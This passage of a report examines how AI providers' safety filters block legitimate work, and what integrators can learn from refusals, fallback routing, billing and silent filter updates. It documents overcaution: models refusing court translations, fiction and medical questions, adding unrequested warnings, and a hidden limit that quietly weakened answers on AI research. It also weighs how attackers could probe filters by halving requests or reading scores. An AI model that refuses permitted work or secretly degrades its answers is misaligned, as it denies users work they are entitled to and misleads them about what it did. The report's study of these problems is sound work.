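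The forum post suggests that the model itself refused the requests, although the press blamed broken safety settings. A Gemini filter returns a code, so a sentence such as "I can't help with that" more likely came from the model, unless the app supplied the wording. If so, the settings may have worked as Google designed them, and switching off every filter had never guaranteed an answer. A survivor would be refused help either way, but an integrator would have to change the prompt or the model instead of the settings.

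All of this rests on one developer's account, and Darcy gave no count of failed requests or examples that outsiders could rerun. But research on court documents makes the account plausible. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) studied a task that clerks at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court perform with models on the court's own servers. They took 100 of the most severe passages from public criminal rulings, mostly about sexual offences against minors, and made 5,200 requests for translations or summaries in four languages. They sent each request three times to five open-weight models.

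| Model | Summaries refused | Translations refused | Translations with an added warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | None |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| Apertus 70B | None | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | None | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | None | None | None |

These refusals came from the models' training, not from a provider's filter. A warning added to a court translation is a smaller problem than a refusal, but it is still an error, because the judges did not write it. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of translations of the same passages into German. On a smaller set of requests, a one-sentence system prompt identifying the court halved Llama's refusal rate. A similar prompt might have helped Darcy, if the model was the obstacle.

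Wuhrmann and colleagues deliberately chose extreme passages, so a court would see a lower refusal rate in everyday use. Qwen3's results show that a model can handle this material without refusing it or commenting on it.

### Blocked novels and erased answers

Later complaints on Google's forums come from individuals, and nobody has independently checked them. In *Completely absurd "Prohibited Content" blocks on literal fiction translations*, a user who was translating *Versatile Mage*, a published Chinese fantasy novel, into Ukrainian reported 20 PROHIBITED_CONTENT errors in a row. The user blamed a chapter in which a fire spirit changes between a childlike and an adult form. The user said the chapter contained nothing sexual but also said it calls the adult form enticing, so it is clear why a child-safety filter reacted. A second user, who was translating Japanese novels into Chinese, described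 blocks that are harder to defend, including blocks on a scene of a child lying awake in a new home and one of two children huddled under a blanket.

In March 2026, users of Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out Gemini, began to report that blocked answers now vanished completely. Previously, the model had stopped partway and left the text it had already written on the screen. In the thread *Content blocked bug*, an apparent reply from Google's staff attributed the change to an update to safety checks. Users objected that they could no longer see which passage had caused the block, and that erased answers still counted towards their quotas. Some said the same request went through on a second attempt, which would suggest that the first block was a mistake.

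Many also complained that the safety sliders in AI Studio did nothing. A user in *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* quoted Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying that the sliders control very old filters that are kept as a fallback for early Gemini models and mostly no longer apply. If the quotation is accurate, the blocks came from something the sliders do not control.

The thread ran to hundreds of messages, but many were daily reminders to Google from the same few people, so its length is a poor measure of how many writers had trouble. Many of the writers also seem to have been working on stories or role-play for their own enjoyment, while Google's terms reserve AI Studio for professional and business use. A ghostwriter who had built tools in AI Studio came closest to reporting a business loss, saying the blocks were putting their business at risk.

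Some of these people switched to another hosted model. The translator of *Versatile Mage* moved to Claude and was pleased with the results. Another AI Studio user moved to Claude Opus 4.6, partly because of the filter and partly because of a faulty input window and the removal of an older Gemini model. A third planned to try Grok. One forum post, *Urgent Feedback*, says many creators are moving to DeepSeek or open-source models but gives no numbers.

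### How often creative work is refused

Many requests to chatbots are for fiction. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined 573,453 English conversations with a free version of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, whose users had agreed to publication. About 34% asked for fiction, and 27% of those conversations were sexually explicit. A few enthusiasts made many of the fiction requests, and the share of fiction fell to 7.1% when Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user.

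No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often providers' filters block fiction requests in a representative sample, and the closest tests measure other things.

In *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, Lai (2025) gave four models the same 20 requests to play the user's girlfriend, in scenes ranging from a sunset date to graphic sex. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20, including the sunset date. GPT-4o wrote the romantic scenes and politely steered away from the explicit ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more permissive but refused the five most graphic requests, and DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent. Lai concludes that romance writers face unpredictable barriers. The differences between models support this, but the study tested girlfriend role-play rather than novel writing, and Claude offered to help with other creative writing when it refused.

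In a much larger test, *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books, half of which had drawn formal complaints in US schools or libraries. Only 30 of the 40,800 answers (0.07%) were refusals. Content warnings were 8 to 15 percentage points more common for the books that had drawn complaints. A library could probably build a book-recommendation service on any of these models, but the test did not cover writing or translating scenes.

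The most recent evidence comes from game design. Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026), in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, tested how well AI models help to design interactive stories. Claude Fable 5 blocked four harmless prompts as "violative cyber content" on repeated attempts. The prompts asked for a plot to fit an existing outline, a set of game rules and two puzzles. Fable 5 took 11 of the benchmark's 15 original tasks, with four prompts each, so the filter blocked about 9% of those 44 prompts. The study was designed to compare the quality of the models' work, not to measure refusals, and 44 prompts are too few for a reliable rate. Still, the label suggests that a filter against hacking can interrupt a game designer whose work has nothing to do with computer security.

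The size of the problem in fiction is therefore unknown. A provider could measure it by running its filters on short excerpts from published novels, with and without the surrounding chapters, and counting how many blocks disappear when the context is included.

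## What an integrator can learn from a rejected request

The researchers who asked Claude Fable 5 for puzzles and game rules learned that a filter had classed their prompts as "violative cyber content". In 2025, Anthropic's API would have returned only the word "refusal". This detail helps an integrator decide what to do next, but it rarely shows which part of the request caused the block.

### From one word to five categories

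When a classifier blocked a reply in 2025, the API set the stop reason field to "refusal" and, according to Anthropic, added no further message. The integrator had to write its own notice for the user. It also had to remove or change the blocked turn in the conversation, or the API would keep refusing.

Anthropic introduced a second field alongside Claude Opus 4.8, according to its *Claude Platform* release notes. The field gives a category and an explanation for the refusal. It started with two categories, "cyber" and "bio", and Anthropic now lists five. Anthropic also uses the categories to decide whether to charge for a refusal that produces no text.

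| Category | What the classifier suspected | Charge if no text arrives (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, exploits or other cyber harm | No |
| bio | Dangerous lab methods or other biological harm | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Work on a competing AI model | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | An attempt to make the model write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Another area of the usage policy | No |
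| None given | The refusal fits no named category | No |

The explanation is written for people to read, and Anthropic warns developers not to build software that depends on its wording, which has already changed. The sample in Anthropic's launch-day guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), began "This request triggered restrictions on violative cyber content". The current sample uses the phrase "could enable cyber harm" instead. Some refusals come with neither a category nor an explanation, which Anthropic describes as normal and permanent.

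An integrator can also miss refusals. The API delivers a refusal as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will not detect it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* points out that when an integrator submits a large batch of requests to run later, the API marks the refused ones as "succeeded". A company that summarises thousands of documents overnight might not notice the missing summaries until a customer complains.

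### Tracing one block

Suppose the hospital app sends a nurse's question about an unusual blood culture, together with the system prompt, several pages of the patient's record and a web search result about the bacterium. The API returns a refusal with the category "bio" and no text.

The integrator can tell from the stop reason that a classifier intervened, because the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text and badly formed requests produce an error. The category rules out the cybersecurity filter. Since no text arrived, the request, rather than the answer, probably triggered the classifier.

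But the response does not identify the passage that triggered the block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. The cause could be a web page that the nurse never saw, with a paragraph on growing bacteria. The response gives no score, so the integrator can't tell a borderline case from a clear one. It also doesn't show whether Anthropic meant to block the request, because the "bio" label covers both intended diversions and mistakes.

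The integrator can look for the cause of a block by removing parts of the request and sending it again. If exactly one of 16 passages caused the block, and the classifier always reacts to it in the same way, four tests that each halve the remaining text will find it. Real requests often don't meet these conditions. The bacterium's name in the record and a lab method in the search result might cause a block only together. If the test puts them in different halves, both halves pass and it finds nothing. Chance or small details can also affect the result, as when Fable 5 answered two cases of Marfan syndrome and refused a third. Anthropic may also retrain the classifier between tests.

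Late blocks are even harder to trace. LatchBio found that on several biology benchmarks, Fable 5.1 usually refused after starting its analysis. In the median case, it had already produced about 1,900 tokens of output and run four commands. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a type of file biologists use for gene-activity data. LatchBio suspects that the raw data triggered the filter, but the commands or the draft analysis could also have triggered it.

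A developer can probably fix a "reasoning_extraction" block in minutes because Anthropic lists the usual causes and the remedy. The causes include a system prompt that tells the model to fill in a scratchpad before answering, and an output format with a field called "reasoning". The remedy is to ask for a short explanation of the answer instead. For "bio" and "cyber" blocks, Anthropic names broad subjects and invites customers to report blocks they think are wrong.

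### Sending the request to another model

An integrator that cannot find what triggered the rejection may still get an answer from a different Claude model, and can arrange this in three ways.

The simplest option is the server fallback described earlier, which runs the blocked request on a substitute model within the same call. If the integrator leaves the choice to Anthropic, the substitute depends on the refusal category. Anthropic recommends no substitute for "reasoning_extraction", so those requests remain refused. An integrator that has already tested a particular substitute can name it if it is on the permitted list. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The reply includes the name of the model that wrote it, and a medical product would need to record that name.

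Server fallback is not available for batches or the small Claude Haiku 5.5 model, and some cloud services don't offer it. In some of these cases, an integrator can install Anthropic's client library in its own app instead. The integrator lists the substitute models once, and the library resends refused requests to them and keeps each conversation on the model that accepted it.

The third way is to write the retry by hand, which gives the most control but leaves more room for error. Providers can keep recently processed text in a prompt cache and reuse it at a lower price. Each model has its own cache, so switching models partway through a long conversation means paying to fill a new one. Anthropic refunds the extra cost with a credit. Server fallback and the client library claim the credit automatically, but an integrator who writes the retry by hand must claim it by resending the request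 within five minutes, without changing the instructions, messages or tools.

No setting turns fallback on for a whole account. Bricken and colleagues warn that the code behind a retry button or a second agent often builds its own request and can leave the fallback out. The user then gets an answer on the first attempt and a refusal on the second. Anthropic suggests recording each refusal and each answer from a fallback model, and sending an alert when the two counts diverge.

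### The June 2026 benchmark episode

Professional testers had to deal with the same settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before launch with fallback on and found the 8% fallback rate mentioned earlier. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The firm counted the substitute model's answers towards Fable 5's score.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the firm also turned fallback on because the API was refusing so many biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score fell to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which would have moved the model from second place to 94th.

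The 37.6-percentage-point difference between the two scores consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 gave about 40% of the correct answers counted in the higher score (37.6 ÷ 93.2).

An app with fallback would get results close to the first score, and an app without it would get the second. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows. A buyer who looked only at Vals AI's overall index would have missed the problem, because counting refusals as failures lowered that index only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

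Okonkwo and colleagues ran their medical tests through the API and expected blocked queries to pass to Opus 4.8 automatically, because Anthropic's launch material described this fallback. But the API listed Fable 5 as the model for all 1,945 refused questions. They took this as a sign that the filter did not work as Anthropic had described.

Okonkwo and colleagues probably did not ask for fallback. Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically, but API customers have to ask for fallback on every request, and the researchers do not mention having done so. Without the setting, the API should return a refusal under Fable 5's name, as it did. An integrator that read only the launch announcement could easily make the same mistake.

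Okonkwo and colleagues might also have learned more from the new fields. They could not tell whether the biology classifier or some undisclosed safeguard had blocked questions about anatomy and inherited disease. The data they list as recorded for each call include the text, the stop reason and the token counts, but not the category, which Anthropic had documented by launch day. A "bio" label on most of the refusals would have nearly settled the question, but would not have explained why a biology filter reacted to a medical exam.

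The June scores no longer describe biology well, because Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August. In other fields, scores with and without fallback can still differ widely. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 195 of 262 tasks in SRE Bench needed help from a substitute model in September. Counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 22.90% to 10.69%. An integrator choosing a model should therefore run its own typical requests with fallback on and off, and compare the results.

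### What a refusal costs

Bricken and colleagues told customers in June that Anthropic did not charge for requests it blocked before any text appeared. By September, Anthropic was charging for such refusals in the three categories marked in the table above. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose categories with few false positives. In every category, if a reply stops partway, the customer pays for the request and the text already received.

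The example below uses Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.2, which are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The substitutes cost $5 and $25, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. The hospital app sends 20,000 tokens, mostly from the patient's record, and a complete reply has 1,000. The example assumes that the September rules still apply, the app does not use the prompt cache, and all the models count tokens the same way.

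| What happens | Charge for Fable 5.2 | Charge for substitute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 answers | 20.0¢ | None | 20.0¢ |
| "bio" block before any text, no fallback | 16.0¢ | None | 16.0¢ |
| "bio" block before any text, Opus 5 answers | 16.0¢ | 12.5¢ | 28.5¢ |
| "cyber" block before any text, Opus 4.8 answers | None | 12.5¢ | 12.5¢ |
| Block after 500 tokens, no fallback | 18.0¢ | None | 18.0¢ |

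A "bio" block followed by a fallback costs 42.5% more than a normal answer, and the answer comes from a weaker model. A "cyber" block with a fallback costs less than a normal answer. For most businesses, these sums are small. If the app sent 100,000 such requests a month and a "bio" block sent 5% of them to the fallback, its bill would rise from $20,000 to $20,425. The extra $425 is probably less than the cost of having an engineer spend a day looking for the cause.

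Anthropic's reason for charging is less convincing for biology companies than for customers in general. Its developer guide says that the three categories produce few false positives, but most of those errors may affect a small number of customers. The false positives also exclude requests that Anthropic meant to divert. If a vaccine researcher's dual-use question goes to Opus 5, the researcher pays for both models, but the diversion isn't counted as a false positive.

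### OpenAI's errors, identifiers and appeals

OpenAI reports a cybersecurity block as an error with the code "cyber_policy", so ordinary error monitoring will catch it. The code is harder to interpret than Anthropic's categories. For most customers, OpenAI returns it after suspicious traffic has passed a threshold and access to the model has been temporarily revoked. The request that produced the error may be harmless, because earlier requests triggered the block.

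For customers with zero data retention (OpenAI does not store their requests and answers), the same code can also mean that OpenAI has blocked a single request. A customer could check by sending a plainly harmless request under the same user's identifier. If it goes through, the problem was probably the earlier request, not revoked access.

An integrator with thousands of users also needs to know which user's requests were rejected. The safety identifiers described earlier let OpenAI limit a cybersecurity suspension to one person, whom it suspends only after warnings and a human review. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, similarly advises its customers to include a user identifier with their requests. Without identifiers, all of a customer's requests share one identity, so a block caused by one person can affect the whole account.

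Identifiers do not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so an app that produces both text and images has to attach them to both kinds of request. OpenAI also expects the integrator to stop a blocked person from opening a new account.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* says that user identifiers allow OpenAI to give "more actionable feedback" about violations. According to OpenAI's technical reference *Safety*, the record of a case contains the user's identifier, whether OpenAI has issued a warning or a deactivation, and a reason, which may be blank. If it is blank, an integrator might learn who caused the problem but have to search its own logs to find out what that person did.

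Suspensions for suspected cybersecurity misuse normally last seven days, but the customer can ask support to restore access sooner. OpenAI's emails about account warnings and closures include a link to appeal, which asks for the organisation's ID and an explanation of the mistake. If OpenAI keeps blocking harmless requests, it asks for the exact message, the model, the time and, if possible, the request ID. An integrator should record these details automatically, since it may be unable to reconstruct them a week later.

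Two posts on OpenAI's forum suggest that an appeal may not reveal the cause of a warning. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes using OpenAI's Codex coding tool to build an export feature for their company's own customer accounts. About a day after finishing the work, the developer received a warning for cyber abuse. The developer appealed and lost, and says the reply didn't identify which prompt caused the warning or which section of the policy applied. An apparent forum reply from OpenAI called the post useful feedback but gave no date for any change.

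The second post, *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, is by a company that suspected someone had stolen one of its API keys. The company says OpenAI rejected its appeal without explaining what OpenAI had found. Both posts give only one side, and OpenAI may have had good reason to act in either case. But if the company was right about the key, just knowing when the offending request was made and which key was used would have helped it block the thief.

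### Whether detailed reasons help attackers

The main argument for secrecy is that attackers can use explanations to work out exactly what a filter blocks. Anthropic used this argument to defend its hidden limit on AI research, but Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that it soon gave up the secrecy. The company evidently decided that customers' need to know outweighed the help to attackers, at least when the explanation is a broad label.

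Attackers learn very little from a label such as "bio", since someone asking about a pathogen can guess which filter blocked the request. They would learn more if the rejection identified the passage that triggered it, but they can often find that passage without help. A program that repeatedly halves a text of 1,000 sentences can isolate a single trigger in about ten tests, which take minutes. A developer at a small clinic may have no such program and could lose an afternoon to the search. Withholding the passage therefore probably hinders honest customers more than skilled attackers, although it may stop casual ones.

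The argument for secrecy is much stronger for scores. Suppose a filter blocks anything above 0.5, and a change of wording lowers a request's score from 0.95 to 0.80. The filter blocks both versions, so an attacker can tell that the new wording helped only by seeing the scores. With them, the attacker can keep revising until a version gets through. Honest customers gain much less from seeing scores, because they mainly need to know what to remove or where else to send the work.

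Charging for refusals does little to stop this kind of probing. At Fable 5.2's price, 10,000 blocked test prompts of 500 tokens each would cost $40 in the "bio" category. In the "cyber" category, they would cost nothing if the filter stopped them before any text appeared. Request limits and suspensions for accounts that keep triggering the filters are probably bigger obstacles.

A provider could reveal which part of a request caused the block without quoting the passage. The hospital's developer would be spared most of the work if they knew the problem was in a search result rather than in the nurse's question or the patient's record. An attacker who wrote the whole request as a single message would learn almost nothing from this.

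Such a report might not always be accurate. A classifier that judges the whole exchange may produce only one score, and a combination of passages may have caused the refusal. But the probe that Cunningham and colleagues describe scores the text token by token, so Anthropic might be able to say roughly where the score rose. It would have to test those reports before customers relied on them, because a wrong one could lead a hospital to delete a harmless page from a patient's record and still get a refusal.

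## Filter changes made without notice

An integrator that works out why its requests fail may have to start again when the provider changes the filter. Choosing a fixed version of the model doesn't prevent this, because the version usually doesn't cover the filter.

### What a version name fixes

An alias such as "gpt-4.1" points to whichever version of a model the provider currently recommends. A dated name such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" is supposed to point to one version permanently. Integrators who want stability use the dated name, which is called pinning.

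Pinning is meant to keep the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, the same. But a provider can still change much else, including classifiers, system prompts and the routing rules that decide where a request goes (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026, *Silent Updates*). Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent if it alters what users get and the provider has not publicly tied it to a named version and a date.

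*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined the documentation and contracts of six companies in October 2026. Anthropic made the firmest promise to keep pinned versions the same, but it excluded safety filters, routing, infrastructure and default settings. The table gives examples from both papers and from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

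| Part of the system | A change under the same name |
|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek moved its alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months |
| Routing | On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Safety filter | On 1 July 2026, Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with a new filter and the same weights |
| System prompt | On three occasions in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered instructions |
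| Servers | OpenAI changes its infrastructure settings a few times a year, which can change a model's answers |

DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic documented their changes, but a customer would have had to check the provider's website to learn of them.

OpenAI's older API returns a code with each answer that identifies the server setup behind it, but its newer API does not. To test how stable the code was, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names, four of them dated, between March and May 2026. Each dated name returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no single code accounted for more than 19% of a model's answers. A new code does not mean that the answers changed, and OpenAI has not published exactly what the codes stand for.

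Answers can also change while a model's dated name stays the same. In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini asked gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 how much to invest in a startup, 5,400 times each time. Both years used the same set of prompts, which varied only the founder's name, pronouns and university. Facchini measured nine effects, such as the extra money the model gave to founders from elite universities. Taken together, the effects differed between the two years by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), although the change in no single effect passed the strictest test. Facchini could not identify the cause and had no record from 2025 of which model had answered. A blocking filter is an unlikely explanation, because the model answered every request in both years.

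### How earlier tests stop applying

Anthropic served Fable 5 with three different sets of filters in its first two months. A company that tested its coding tool in June would have underestimated how often it would be blocked after 1 July, when the new cybersecurity classifier began to flag more harmless programming. A hospital that tested Fable 5 on everyday medical questions in July would have overestimated how often it would be blocked after 7 August. Anthropic announced both changes, but the model's name stayed the same, so each customer's old results would still have been filed under the current name.

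A filter change can also invalidate an integrator's design decisions. A prompt reworded to avoid one false positive may trigger the next version of the filter. An integrator that saw no blocked requests in testing may have decided that a fallback was not worth building, and its software will then be unable to handle refusals from a stricter filter.

If a filter change isn't announced, the integrator has to find it in its own results. Suppose the old filter blocked none of the hospital app's requests and the new one blocks 0.5%. If blocks fall independently, a test of 100 typical requests has a 39% chance of including at least one blocked request (1 − 0.995^100), and a test of 500 has a 92% chance. At the 20 cents per answer worked out earlier, the larger test costs about $100, or $36,500 a year if the hospital runs it daily.

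The integrator can monitor live traffic at no extra cost. An app with 100,000 requests a month would have about 17 requests blocked on the first day, but users would already have been affected by the time the integrator saw the blocks. The integrator would also have to rule out a change in what users were asking, which it could do by resending requests that had passed the week before. If several of them now fail repeatedly, a change in users' requests is not the cause.

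Security companies need to be more careful with such tests. A nightly batch of questions about malware might push an account over OpenAI's threshold for suspicious traffic and cause the company to lose access to the model.

### A different model and a hidden limit

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the company's first launch with the extra safeguards it reserves for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI warned the same day that these safeguards might affect developers doing security work while it calibrated its policies and classifiers.

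A week later, a user of the coding tool Codex noticed that the model had slowed down during the afternoon and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that an older model, GPT-5.2, was answering. The user added in the resulting discussion, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), that the switching had returned even after they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

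In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user pasted what appears to be a company statement. It attributed the rerouting to cybersecurity checks and promised notices throughout Codex to tell users when it happened. Codex displayed such a notice by late April, according to the developer blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026).

One user's log and a pasted statement show that OpenAI rerouted users before notifying them in the product, but not how many users were affected. The log had always included the name of the model that answered, but only someone already suspicious would have checked it. Integrators were better informed because OpenAI's stated policy for the API was to return an error when it revoked access, rather than substitute a weaker model.

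Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5's help with AI research, described earlier, was harder to detect. The day after the model's release in June, Anthropic agreed to make the limit visible but warned that a visible safeguard would produce more false positives.

The hidden limit did not meet Abraham and Bucknall's definition of a silent update, because the system card had disclosed it for a named model on its release date. But the disclosure did not help a researcher who received a poor answer tell whether the cause was the safeguard, a badly written prompt or a problem too hard for the model. Anyone testing Fable 5 on such work would have recorded the weak answers as a lack of ability.

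Customers may be better off with a visible filter even if it makes many more mistakes. Suppose a visible refusal delays a researcher by ten minutes, enough time to try another model, while a secretly weakened answer wastes an eight-hour day. A visible filter could then wrongly flag up to 48 times as many requests as a hidden one before researchers lost more time overall. Both durations are invented, but a researcher can start working around a refusal immediately and may never discover that an answer was weakened.

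### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard (August 2026) rates nine providers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, release notes and safety evaluations. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI scored highest with 23, Anthropic got 20 and Meta came last with 8.

| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives models dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 |
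| Publishes release notes | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Points out safety-related changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |
| Lets outsiders match a served model to its published evaluation | 0 |

The total score includes matters unrelated to filters, such as how long a provider supports old models, so an integrator worried about filters would learn more from the fourth row. Only two of the nine providers flagged changes to refusals, filters or content policy in their release notes.

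The zero in the last row reflects a strict test. An API response contains the model's name, but customers cannot check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it are the ones the provider evaluated. Even a completely honest provider would fail this test unless it had built a way to prove that they are. Anthropic came closest, by naming the exact version it had evaluated.

One author scored all the providers, and the other checked the evidence for each score but did not score independently. The scorecard also measures disclosure, not how often filters changed, so a provider that rarely alters its filters could score badly. A provider with excellent release notes could still leave out an important change.

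Even a well-documented model version may behave differently on another company's servers. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies default content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. An integrator that tests a GPT model through OpenAI and then deploys it through Azure has therefore itself changed the filters, perhaps without realising it.

### Watching a model from outside

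Chauvin and colleagues developed a very cheap way to detect some undisclosed changes. Before a model writes each token, it gives every possible token a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. A change to the model almost always shifts these numbers, even if the answer stays the same.

The method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, because the provider's servers process each request alongside others and may use different hardware. The monitor therefore collects many replies and compares averages:

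S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here *a* is a token's average log probability in the earlier replies, *b* is its average in the later ones and *n* is the number of tokens compared. If one token's average moves from −0.5 to −2.2 and another's from −1.5 to −1.0, S is (1.7 + 0.5) / 2, or 1.1.

In laboratory tests on five small models, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly monitoring with it would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods.

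Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each one model at one provider) every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes, of which 34 were on open-weight models that hosting companies served and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

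Most of the changes were to open-weight models, partly because most of the monitored endpoints served them. But open-weight models also seem to have changed more often. If every endpoint at OpenAI, xAI and Azure served a closed model and the rest served open-weight ones, there were 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years of monitoring for open-weight models and three in 11.3 for closed ones. That is about four times the rate, although three changes are too few for a reliable comparison. If a customer moves to an open-weight model on another company's servers, that company can still change it without notice.

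These were suspected changes, because the researchers had no record of what the providers had done. They asked four companies about some of the early cases. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

This kind of monitoring could easily miss a change to a safety filter. The letter "x" is harmless, so both a loose classifier and a strict one should let it through. A separate classifier also does not alter the model's probabilities. A provider could double the number of medical questions it blocks without changing S. The monitor would also have missed February's rerouting in Codex unless OpenAI had flagged the monitor's own account. The absence of detected changes at OpenAI is therefore good evidence that its models were stable, but almost no evidence about its filters.

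Many APIs do not return probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues could get them from only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the answer. It looks for prompts to which a model gives two different first tokens about equally often. A tiny change to the model can alter how often each token appears, so sending the same prompt repeatedly reveals the change. The paper reports tests on 131 endpoints. The method uses short prompts, so it has the same weakness with filters.

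Integrators could still borrow the idea. A hospital could keep a test set of a few dozen legitimate requests that barely pass the filter, or pass only on some attempts, instead of testing hundreds of typical ones. If the filter is tightened slightly, these requests should be affected first. Nobody appears to have tested this on a provider's live filter, and finding such requests would take some trial and error.

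Outsiders who want to publish their findings may also face legal obstacles. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers' terms either restrict benchmarking or ban competitive uses so broadly that benchmarking might be included. They propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

### Advance notice, version labels and old filters

Providers have a good reason not to announce every change in advance. After Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's filters, Anthropic had a new classifier in service within three weeks. If Anthropic had been required to give customers 30 days' notice, and the model had been available, anyone who knew the technique could have kept using it during that period. Other attackers might also have learned from the notice that a weakness existed. A notice requirement can hurt honest customers too, because it may delay corrections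 to false positives.

A public record made after the change avoids most of this problem. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log any change to classifiers, system prompts or routing within a fixed period. An integrator that saw refusals double could check the log to see whether a filter change was a likely cause. The provider would not have to publish the new rules or delay an urgent repair.

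Their proposal would also require a full new safety evaluation whenever a change significantly altered refusals on a fixed set of test prompts. This is harder to justify for every filter change, because providers might make fewer improvements if each one needed a full evaluation. Anthropic's August update, for example, might well have triggered the requirement because it greatly reduced the number of blocked biology questions. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as examples and acknowledge that a provider could tune its system to pass the fixed tests while its behaviour changed elsewhere.

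Facchini proposes that every API response identify the model that produced it. If the response also identified the filter version, an integrator could compare refusal rates before and after a change without searching any website. It could also see when two of its customers were getting different filters during a gradual rollout. Attackers would learn from the label that a filter had changed, but they can usually learn that anyway when a jailbreak stops working.

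Labeling each filter version is much safer than giving customers a right to keep using old ones. An integrator can reasonably ask to stay on last year's model, but if customers could stay on last month's filter, an attacker would choose the version with a known weakness. Providers could perhaps let vetted customers keep an old filter for a few weeks while they test the new one, unless the change fixes a serious flaw.

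Planned changes are easier to announce in advance. Anthropic spent weeks preparing the August biology update, which mainly let harmless questions through. A week's warning would have given medical software companies time to schedule new tests, and it probably would not have helped an attacker.

Voluntary promises of notice may not be enough. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. Some providers state notice periods for retiring a model in their documentation, but in the two cases Facchini could check, Mistral and OpenAI each gave three months' notice instead of the promised six. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. A similar exception in a rule requiring notice of filter changes could make the rule meaningless, because a provider can describe almost any filter change as a safety measure.

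Some business customers want stability. GitHub (2026) promised business customers of its Copilot coding assistant that GPT-5.3-Codex would remain available for a year, until February 2027, to give them time for their own security and safety reviews. However, a model's filters can still change while it remains available.

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest a stronger guarantee called attestation. The provider would run the model inside a protected part of the hardware that records the exact weights and settings, including those of the classifiers. The hardware would sign each answer with a key tied to that record. Any change to the filter would produce a different record, so a customer could detect it without seeing how the filter works. The provider would have to cooperate, and Ristea and Mavroudis expect the hardware, engineering and key management to be expensive at commercial scale.

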